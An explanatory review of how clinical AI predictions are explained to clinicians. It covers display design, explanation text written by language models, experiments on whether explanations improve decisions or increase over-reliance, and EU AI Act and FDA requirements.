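Clinicians in all three studies wanted a simple first view with more detail available. One Bristol doctor wanted to "click down and get deeper", but also said that clicking through several pages would be distracting. Nurses in Pittsburgh tended to prefer a simple, fixed display, while physicians preferred one they could explore. The Dresden ventilator interface keeps its first view simple by putting most explanations on a second screen.

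Some systems hide the explanation until the clinician asks for it, typically after disagreeing with the prediction. Sheng and colleagues recommend this to save time. But a clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction has no reason to open the explanation. A missing or out-of-date input that could change the alert should therefore stay on the first screen.

Another option is to hide the prediction until clinicians have entered their own. Nine of the 12 professionals thought this might help less experienced colleagues in particular. Three objected that in an emergency such as sepsis, staff need to see a high-risk prediction immediately.

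The detailed view can also let clinicians change an input and see the new prediction. Sheng and colleagues warn against changing one measurement while leaving a related one fixed, such as raising blood pressure but not heart rate. Changing treatment inputs is more dangerous. One kidney specialist imagined adjusting a patient's medicines on the screen to see how blood pressure would respond, but an ordinary prediction model can't predict the effect of changing a treatment, just as the toy model can't predict the effect of stopping oxygen.

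### Text or chart

Rago and colleagues tested whether the format of an explanation matters as much as its content. They recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP scores in a bar chart. Half also saw occlusion scores in a chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Display | Public | Medical students |
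|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Among both medical students and the public, occlusion text did significantly better than the SHAP chart, but the occlusion chart did not. Rago and colleagues therefore suggest that format is often the critical factor. The direct comparison of occlusion text with the occlusion chart supports this only for the public. Medical students, who are more like the clinicians who would use such a tool, rated the two about equally. They also trusted the occlusion chart significantly more than the SHAP chart, which suggests that content mattered to them.

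The experiment did not include SHAP scores as text, because the researchers could not find a short sentence that described them fairly. "If she had no difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 31 points lower" fully describes an occlusion score. An equally accurate sentence about a SHAP score would have to mention an average over many combinations of features. Without SHAP text as a fourth display, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of format from the effect of content.

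Participants also had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. A note above each explanation had told them how to read the percentages, but only the students judging occlusion did reliably better than guessing, and they were right only about 40% of the time. Yet 86% of the students had correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four cases, so people can evidently find the longest bar without knowing what its length means.

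### Explanations worded by language models

Several research teams now use language models to turn SHAP scores into sentences. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes the usual process for a system that classifies heart rhythms:

1. The prediction model produces its output.
2. SHAP scores the features.
3. The software fills in a prompt with the prediction, the model's confidence, the starting value and the top features. Each feature has its name, measured value, score and direction.
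4. The language model writes a report that covers the prediction, the main features, their interpretation and some cautions.

Other teams use different prompts. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* adds statistics about other patients to the prompt, such as the share who use tobacco, so that the explanation can compare the patient with them. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a stricter prompt that contains only the predicted probabilities and SHAP scores and forbids the language model from adding diagnoses, treatments or causes.

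That restriction matters because language models can produce fluent statements that the prompt doesn't support. For the toy patient, "fast breathing and high lactate add most to the 50% risk" is a fair summary of the scores. "Fast breathing and high lactate suggest sepsis" may be medically sound, but the toy model contains no information about sepsis.

There are few figures for how often the text departs from the scores. In *NEURON* (2026), the features mentioned in the text accounted for an average of 94% of the total SHAP importance over 30 runs. This measures how much the text omits, but it doesn't detect invented claims. The sentence about sepsis would score 89% despite the invented diagnosis, because it mentions features worth 40 of the toy patient's 45 points.

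In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. This would catch a claim that high lactate lowered the risk, but it could still miss the reference to sepsis, which has no entry in the table.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) goes further by splitting the text into single claims and checking each one, including claims about the value of obtaining missing data. The paper relies on a distinction between an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is) and its faithfulness (how well it reflects the model). Better writing can easily make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

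It is also unclear how clinicians respond to these texts. *NEURON* reports that its text scored much higher than SHAP on "human-aligned" criteria, with 0.79 against 0.27 for helping people make sense of the prediction. These scores don't show how clinicians would use the text on a ward. The closest evidence on decisions comes from a trial, covered in the next section, that added clinical text to SHAP charts.

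*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes a reasonable case for text, since a waterfall chart is hard to study while putting a patient under anaesthetic. The review recommends tying the text to verified SHAP scores and clinical knowledge bases, and recording the source of each statement. It also recommends including what adjustments should follow. SHAP scores can't supply that advice, so it would have to come from a separate guideline, and the screen should make that clear.

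A developer may not need a language model to present a short list of features. If the software fills in a fixed template, as MYCIN did, the text can't include a made-up diagnosis. One such template is "[feature] adds [number] percentage points".

### A screen for the toy patient

Suppose the toy patient is breathing fast and receiving oxygen, but nobody has measured lactate today. The first screen could look like this:

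```
RISK OF DETERIORATION
20% if lactate is normal, 50% if lactate is high
(5% with no warning signs. Alert threshold: 30%)

LACTATE NOT MEASURED TODAY
The result could change the alert.

POINTS ADDED, COMPARED WITH A PATIENT WITH NO SIGNS
                     Lactate normal   Lactate high
Fast breathing            +10             +20
Lactate                     0             +20
Oxygen treatment           +5              +5

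[Values and times]    [Trends]    [About the scores]
```

Each column plus the starting 5% adds up to the risk at the top. The notice leaves the decision about testing to the clinician. Staff in Bristol thought colleagues would accept a system more readily if it offered options instead of instructions.

"Values and times" would open the available-input display, here with invented readings:

| Input | Latest value | Usual range | Recorded |
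|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 28 a minute | 12 to 20 | 10 minutes ago |
| Lactate | 4.1 mmol/L | Up to 2 | 26 hours ago, not used |
| Oxygen treatment | Yes | | Current |

"Trends" would show graphs of these measurements and the risk. "About the scores" would explain that the 5 points for oxygen are not a reason to stop giving it.

Some of these choices have support from clinicians, though mostly in the form of stated preferences. The rest are judgements.

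| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Short list of features | Preferences in several small studies |
| Plain names, percentages and a baseline risk | Requests in Pittsburgh |
| Values and trends available on demand | Requests in Pittsburgh and Bristol, and use in VBridge |
| Missing-input notice on the first screen | Judgement |
| Two possible risks instead of one | Judgement |
| Scores printed in percentage points | Judgement |
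| Fixed wording instead of a language model | Judgement |

Showing two possible risks is the most debatable choice. It conveys the uncertainty caused by the missing result, but it makes the table harder to read, and a second missing input would require four columns. A real system with many inputs would probably have to show a risk range and move the detailed scores to another screen.

The hospital would also have to decide whether to alert staff before the lactate result arrives. The average risk in the earlier figures is 38%, so alerting would be defensible, but four in ten of those alerts would be for patients whose lactate came back normal.

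## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Most experiments on this question measure how far clinicians follow a system's advice, because that is easier to measure than whether they decide well. The few that include wrong advice provide little evidence that explanations help clinicians catch the mistakes.

### Weight of advice

Researchers often ask a clinician for an estimate, show the system's advice and then ask for the estimate again. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the clinician moves:

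weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the toy patient's risk at 20%. The system shows 50%, and the doctor changes the estimate to 35%. The doctor has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points separating the first estimate from the system's, so the weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

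The move to 35% is an improvement only if the system is right. The correct risk is 50% if the patient's lactate is high, but 20% if somebody entered another patient's result and this patient's lactate is normal.

| Lactate result | Correct risk | Error before advice | Error after advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 30 points | 15 points | 0.5 |
| Another patient's | 20% | 0 points | 15 points | 0.5 |

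If an explanation led the doctor to adopt the advice completely, the error would disappear when the lactate result was correct and double to 30 points when it was wrong. A good explanation would lead clinicians to give more weight to correct advice and less to incorrect advice. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both kinds of advice.

### Correct advice only

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that an explanation had a clear effect. The researchers recruited healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's medical history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the system's prediction and estimated again. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation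 as well. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had most influenced the prediction and listed diagnoses that were not in the history but would have changed it.

The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. At least half of the participants therefore kept their first estimate when they saw only the prediction. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the system had correctly predicted a heart attack, so moving towards the advice made an estimate more accurate.

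An explained false alarm might have influenced people just as strongly, but the experiment didn't include one. Panigutti and colleagues suspect something similar, because the explanation influenced people even though most found it unsatisfying. One doctor complained that it made the decision "lengthy and arduous".

Their version of the formula also ignores direction. If the advice is 100%, someone who moves from 40% down to 10% gets a weight of 0.5, the same as someone who moves from 40% up to 70%. Anyone who moved away from the advice would therefore appear to have followed it.

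*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. The researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that people may respond differently to wrong advice. When all the advice is correct, a clinician who agrees with everything gets the same result as one who checks every prediction carefully.

### Advice that nobody scored

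Other experiments measure how much clinicians follow advice without establishing whether the advice was right. One of these, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice, with six cases for each of three displays. The first display showed only the result, the second added SHAP scores, and the third showed the result, SHAP scores and a clinical explanation.

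| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |
| Trust score | About 26 | About 29 | About 31 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The figures for weight of advice and trust are averages of the published results for faculty, fellows and residents, weighted by group size.

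Clinicians followed the advice most when they saw the clinical explanation. But that display also held the most information, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the medical content, the wording or the amount of material made the difference. A fourth display with the clinical explanation but no SHAP scores would have helped separate these possibilities. The extra material didn't seem to deter clinicians, who found all three displays about equally free of unnecessary complexity.

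The effect differed greatly between departments, which the averages don't show. For emergency clinicians, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the full display. In surgical departments it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance, although surgical staff trusted the full display significantly more. These groups were small, but the results suggest that a display can increase clinicians' trust without changing what they do.

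None of these measures shows that the final decisions were better. A medical reason for a recommendation may be what a doctor needs to assess it, but it may also make a bad recommendation sound sensible.

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) tested an explanation that contained almost no real information. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna each read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care. The researchers told the physicians that two independent AI systems would advise them and that one would explain its reasoning. In fact, both systems gave the same figure, which came from a formula based on an existing Covid-19 score. The explanation was a graphic that mixed real and fictional factors, with all its values generated at random.

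The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers asked the physicians in February 2023 how much they had trusted each system, the median was 7 out of 10 with the graphic and 4 without it. This was at least seven months after the last session, so the answers depend on fairly old memories. Even so, it is worrying that physicians may trust a system more when it shows random values than when it shows no explanation.

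The graphic was not a genuine explanation, so the similar weights don't show that a genuine one would have had no effect. Some physicians had questioned parts of the graphic, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that these doubts may have made them more sceptical of the advice.

An average weight of advice can be misleading because it can combine very different responses. The overall median in this study was 0.33, but the physicians did not change their estimate at all in 30% of cases. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, meaning that they typically moved halfway towards the system's estimate.

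Sivaraman and colleagues couldn't score the advice in their study because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their 24 intensive care clinicians each decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain four patients' intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians had no advice for one patient, a written recommendation for the next, a written recommendation and a SHAP chart for another, and a chart of alternative treatments for the last.

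Adding the SHAP chart to the recommendation raised the advice's usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale but did not noticeably change decisions. Clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version of the advice they saw, and 33% of the time when they had no advice. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the gap between 33% and 42% is two decisions.

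Counting only full agreement misses much of what the clinicians did, because twelve of them negotiated with the system, accepting part of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing the rest. For instance, a clinician might increase the fluids as advised but wait an hour or two before starting a vasopressor. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it.

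The SHAP chart also explained only one of the model's two steps. The model sorts patients into 750 groups, then recommends a treatment for each group. Even if the chart was accurate, it showed only why a patient belonged to a particular group, not why the treatment suited that group. One clinician couldn't see why a low urea result should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice.

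### Wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in 17 written cases. Five cases had no advice. The other 12 had recommendations that the researchers had made up, eight of them good and four deliberately bad. Five specialists had already scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst.

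The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always chosen the top recommendation. Good recommendations raised the average to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and bad ones lowered it significantly to 0.299, so the effects cancelled out overall.

The loss from a bad recommendation was therefore about twice the gain from a good one. On these averages, a system has to be right about 68% of the time to do more good than harm, although this threshold is very uncertain because the gain from good advice was small. The simulated system was right 67% of the time, so a more accurate system could have a better overall effect.

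Each recommendation came with one of four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based: four parts of the patient's history that contributed | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic: prescribing advice written by specialists | 0.390 | 0.327 |

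With bad advice, only the feature-based explanation produced a score significantly below the 0.357 for unaided decisions. Clinicians scored 0.262 with that explanation and 0.298 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that listing features did not protect clinicians from bad advice and may have made its effect worse.

When the advice was bad, the specialists' heuristics scored highest, although this could also be chance. One heuristic favoured sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A heuristic like this gives a clinician independent medical knowledge to compare with the recommendation, whereas a feature list describes only the recommendation.

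Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger test, involving chest X-rays, in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was causing patients' breathing failure. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

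Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, according to PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the standard model with explanations raised accuracy from that baseline by just over four percentage points. The biased model lowered it by over 11 points without explanations and by about nine with them, so the explanations recovered only about two of the points lost.

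The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this had good reason to distrust the model's lung or heart diagnoses.

The result may not carry over fully to tabular data. An image explanation can highlight an area of an X-ray and leave the viewer to work out what is wrong with it. A bar labelled "bone density" in a chart explaining a pneumonia prediction would be harder to miss. But many errors in tabular data are less obvious, and the trial shows that developers can't assume clinicians will notice a warning just because it is on the screen.

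Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked when treatment recommendations were dangerous. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. For each of six patients with sepsis, they prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Four recommendations were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Each came with four explanations on the same screen, one of which ranked the five most important features.

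Physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. They rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but there was no clear sign that the explanations were the reason.

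The explanations had little chance to help, because Nagendran and colleagues used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. Nothing in them could reveal the error to a physician. The researchers did this to avoid a much larger experiment, and they list it as a limitation. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how physicians would have done without them.

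### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to protect a clinician from bad advice:

1. The system gives bad advice.
2. The clinician sees an explanation of it.
3. The clinician notices something wrong with the explanation, or finds nothing in it to justify the advice.
4. The clinician rejects the advice.

The process can fail at step 3 because the explanation may contain no sign of the error. If the toy patient's record contains another patient's high lactate, the importance chart looks the same as it would if the toy patient's lactate really were high. This supports the "false hope" argument.

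Step 3 can also fail when the clinician overlooks a warning, as many did in the X-ray trial. Time pressure probably makes this more likely.

Even a clinician who reads the explanation may not get to step 4. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians gave advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. People may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was good. This would fit the higher trust that physicians in Vienna reported in the system with the random graphic, but not their estimates, which followed that system no more closely than the other.

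Importance charts should work best for catching errors that put something odd near the top of the list, such as the asthma effect in the pneumonia models. They are much less useful when the error involves a plausible value for a sensible feature, or information the model never had.

### What clinicians report and what they do

In several of these experiments, people's opinions of an explanation did not match its effect on their decisions.

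| Study | Effect of the explanation on opinions | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | No significant change in stated trust | Moved further towards the advice |
| Laxar and colleagues | More trust, as remembered later | No significant change |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Rated the advice more useful | Agreed about as often |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, surgical staff | More trust | No significant change |

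The eye-tracking study found a similar mismatch. How useful physicians said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

Higher trust ratings, such as those for feature importance in the survey by Brown and colleagues, are weak evidence that an explanation improves clinicians' decisions, and developers can't use them to show that it makes care safer. The ratings may still matter to a hospital, because staff may refuse to use a system they distrust.

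Decision times are also hard to interpret. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians who agreed with a decision-support tool took a median of 48 seconds per case when they saw only its score and 38 seconds when they also saw an explanation. When they disagreed, they took 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 seconds with the explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers interpret the faster agreement as over-reliance, and clinicians may well have stopped thinking once the explanation confirmed their view.

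Practice may also have made clinicians faster, because the cases with explanations always came last. Physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study saw explanations in random order and still sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on their first patient to 152 on their last. Practice doesn't explain why disagreeing seemed to take longer with an explanation. That may be because a clinician who disagrees has more reason to read the explanation closely.

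### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

One remedy for over-reliance is to make clinicians commit to a decision before they see the advice. Panigutti and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These are design features that make people think before accepting a recommendation.

Any experiment that measures weight of advice has to ask participants for an estimate before showing them the advice. The experiments in Vienna and on blood products therefore can't show whether estimating first helped. They may also understate how much the same displays would influence staff in a hospital where staff see the prediction first.

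Another proposal, which Laxar and colleagues take from Goldberg and others, is that the doctor and the system each give reasons and question the other's. This would make it harder to accept a number without thinking. It would also take longer, and the physicians in Vienna spent only about three minutes on each patient without this exchange.

A disagreement can also prompt a new test. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study mentioned wanting more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which helps predict whether fluids will work. One said they would do both if the AI disagreed with them about fluids. Testing seems more promising than a longer explanation because it provides evidence that the model didn't have. Repeating the toy patient's lactate test would settle the matter, which no chart could do. But a test prompted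 by disagreement won't help a clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction, and neither will an explanation that staff open only when they disagree.

Teaching clinicians about machine learning may not improve their decisions, even if it makes them rely less on its recommendations. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% among those who said they were extremely familiar. But accuracy tended to fall as familiarity rose.

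The 5% figure is suspicious in any case, because someone who picked one of the 24 scored drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and paid each with a $20 gift card, so some of the self-described experts may have answered without paying attention. If so, the experiment would also understate the effect of advice on clinicians who did pay attention.

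### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Recent reviews focus more on clinicians' opinions than on their decisions. For example, the reviews by Liu and colleagues (2025) and Van Dort and colleagues (2026) mainly cover what hospital staff want from explanations and what they think of them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

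Even the better studies often leave out clinicians or their decisions. Another of the eight studies compared three types of explanation on 118 people who were not medical experts, and a third study surveyed 97 clinicians.

A meta-analysis of the experiments on tabular data would be hard to interpret because weight of advice, agreement and accuracy measure different things. It would also average experiments that used only correct advice with others that included bad advice, which would hide the most important difference between them.

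The evidence is also very uneven across the three kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Tests of its effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Several experiments, with mixed effects on how far clinicians follow advice and no clear protection against bad advice |
| Rule-based explanation | No experiment that separates its effect from that of other explanations |
| Available-input display | No experiment |

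The specialists' heuristics in the antidepressant study describe good prescribing rather than the model's logic, even though they look like rules. Bergomi and colleagues showed clinicians rules fitted to a model, but always alongside two other explanations, so the high rate of agreement doesn't show what effect the rules had.

A fair test would show some clinicians only the prediction and others the prediction with one kind of explanation. It would include both right and wrong advice, and the wrong advice would have several causes, because each kind of explanation should expose different mistakes. An available-input display might show that a lactate result was old, but it couldn't show that the model had learned something false about asthma. A rule or an importance chart might show the false lesson about asthma but not the age of the lactate result. If every error had the same cause, the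 explanation that came out best could depend on which cause was chosen.

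## What do regulators ask for, and what do hospital systems show?

The EU AI Act requires companies to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output, but it doesn't require an explanation of each prediction. These duties won't apply to most medical software until August 2028. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

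### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For a sepsis alert, the deployer would normally be the hospital. Three of its articles deal with explanation, and each protects a different group of people.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions |
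| 14 | Provider, sometimes with measures for the deployer to carry out | Staff who oversee the system | Make it possible to understand, override and stop the system |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or unsafe. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a company whose system produces no explanations would have nothing to describe. They need to specify the input data only "when appropriate".

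The best argument for the common claim comes from the article's first paragraph, which has no such exception and requires providers to design every high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. This could mean that nobody can interpret a 50% risk from a black box with 55 features unless the software also shows where the figure came from. It could also mean that a hospital can interpret the figure if it knows what the 50% refers to, how accurate the system is and for which patients. The second reading seems closer to the text, because the article deals with explanations in a separate, conditional part. Technical standards, which are late, may eventually settle the matter.

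The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the staff in charge of human oversight to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account. These could include a SHAP chart or a good manual.

Providers must also enable these staff to "remain aware" that people tend to over-rely on automated output. Such awareness may not help much, since the clinicians in Pavia knew that the model made mistakes and still accepted most of them.

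### When a patient can demand an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* comes closest to a right to explanation, but it covers little of medicine. The right applies only to systems in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses such as credit scoring, while medical devices usually count as high-risk through the product safety laws in Annex I. A patient whose doctor acted on an ordinary deterioration score would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article.

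Annex III of the EU AI Act includes a few AI systems used in health care. One entry (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the triage of emergency patients. Another covers systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive certain services. The European Commission gives the example of software that both invites people to mammograms and evaluates whether they are eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that entry.

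Even when the right applies, the hospital doesn't have to explain the model's arithmetic. Suppose an emergency department used the toy model for triage and gave a patient low priority because the predicted risk was 10%. The hospital would have to explain what part the prediction played and what else the decision was based on. The triage nurse's own account might be enough without Shapley values, but a list of Shapley values alone would not be, because it leaves out what the nurse saw and decided.

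Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc assumes that the other law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The relevant GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose doctor made the final decision.

### When the EU rules start

The original start date for most of the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two new dates for Articles 13 and 14:

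| Type of system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm CMS lists medical devices among the products with the later date. Some triage software may also be a medical device, and its developers would be safer planning for the earlier date.

Many systems will stay exempt after the start date. If a company sells at least one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis tool in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals.

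The Commission could also narrow these duties. By August 2027 it has to specify where it will limit them because product safety law already gives equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 are among those it can limit, so nobody yet knows exactly what they will require of medical devices.

The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so patients probably can't use the right to an explanation before then.

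Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short lesson on reading importance charts would be a sensible measure.

### The FDA's independent review test

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

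1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct the decision.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails one of these tests is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The fourth criterion is therefore a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a general requirement to explain predictions.

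The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version that was three weeks old. The FDA's commissioner had presented the earlier version as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that it kept many of the existing policies. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

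Innolitics' consultancy transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) describes the information the FDA recommends that developers provide. They should state who the software is for and which patients it covers, and list the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they used to develop it, and how it performed in clinical studies. All of this can go in the labelling, so a clinician may never see it during a shift.

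The FDA's last recommendation is that the software's output for each patient should include relevant information about that patient, including unknowns such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". This is close to an available-input display. The doctor should be able to see that a lactate result is missing, or that the software received an unexpected value such as 40. The FDA doesn't prescribe a layout or say how old a result has to be before the software should flag it.

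The FDA also thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as how it matched the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A rule that is part of the model shows this well, but a rule fitted to a black-box model may not, and feature importance shows it only partly.

Independent review also requires some medical basis for the recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure based on practice guidelines, which a trained doctor can read and judge. A prediction learned from hospital records may have no guideline behind it. In the antidepressant experiment, the specialists' heuristics came closer to providing a medical basis than the feature lists did.

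The FDA warns against information overload and suggests showing the most important information first, with more detail available. This advice fits what clinicians in Pittsburgh and Bristol asked for. Developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether a display allows independent review, because adding a chart doesn't establish that it does.

### Why the test excludes most bedside alarms

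In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA adds that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert prompted them.

In the FDA's examples, oversight depends heavily on timing. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a device under FDA oversight. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate escalation of care would also remain under oversight as a device.

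The toy model would almost certainly be a device if a hospital used it to trigger an urgent response. Its lactate result and a nurse's occasional count of the breathing rate would probably pass the first criterion, because the FDA doesn't generally treat separate routine measurements as a pattern. But the model's readable scoring table wouldn't give a nurse more time. The FDA's most detailed advice on explanations is therefore written for slower decisions than those in most of this field's experiments.

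This seems a sensible place to draw the line. Physicians in the eye-tracking study gave the explanations little extra attention even when the advice was dangerous. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid a safety review by adding an explanation that staff have no time to read.

### The federal health-IT rule

A separate American rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that sell certified electronic health record software. The federal health-IT office finalised it in December 2023, and its requirements for predictive tools took effect in January 2025. Companies must give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, the patients in its training data, its performance and any outside validation.

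About half of the Dutch clinicians had asked for this kind of background. But none of the 31 items explains an individual prediction, so hospital staff could have them all and still not know that a prediction used the previous day's lactate result.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so hospitals should check whether the proposal has become final before relying on the rule.

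### Which explanations would help

None of these rules requires a particular kind of explanation. The table shows which kinds would help most with the main demands.

| Demand | Source | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Show missing or unexpected inputs | FDA | Available-input display |
| Help staff notice anomalies | AI Act, Article 14 | Available-input display, and sometimes feature importance |
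| Show how the logic applies to this patient | FDA | A rule that is part of the model; feature importance only partly |
| Help staff interpret the output | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Any of the three, with instructions |
| Describe accuracy and validation | AI Act, FDA and HTI-1 | None of the three |
| Describe the training data | FDA and HTI-1 | None of the three |
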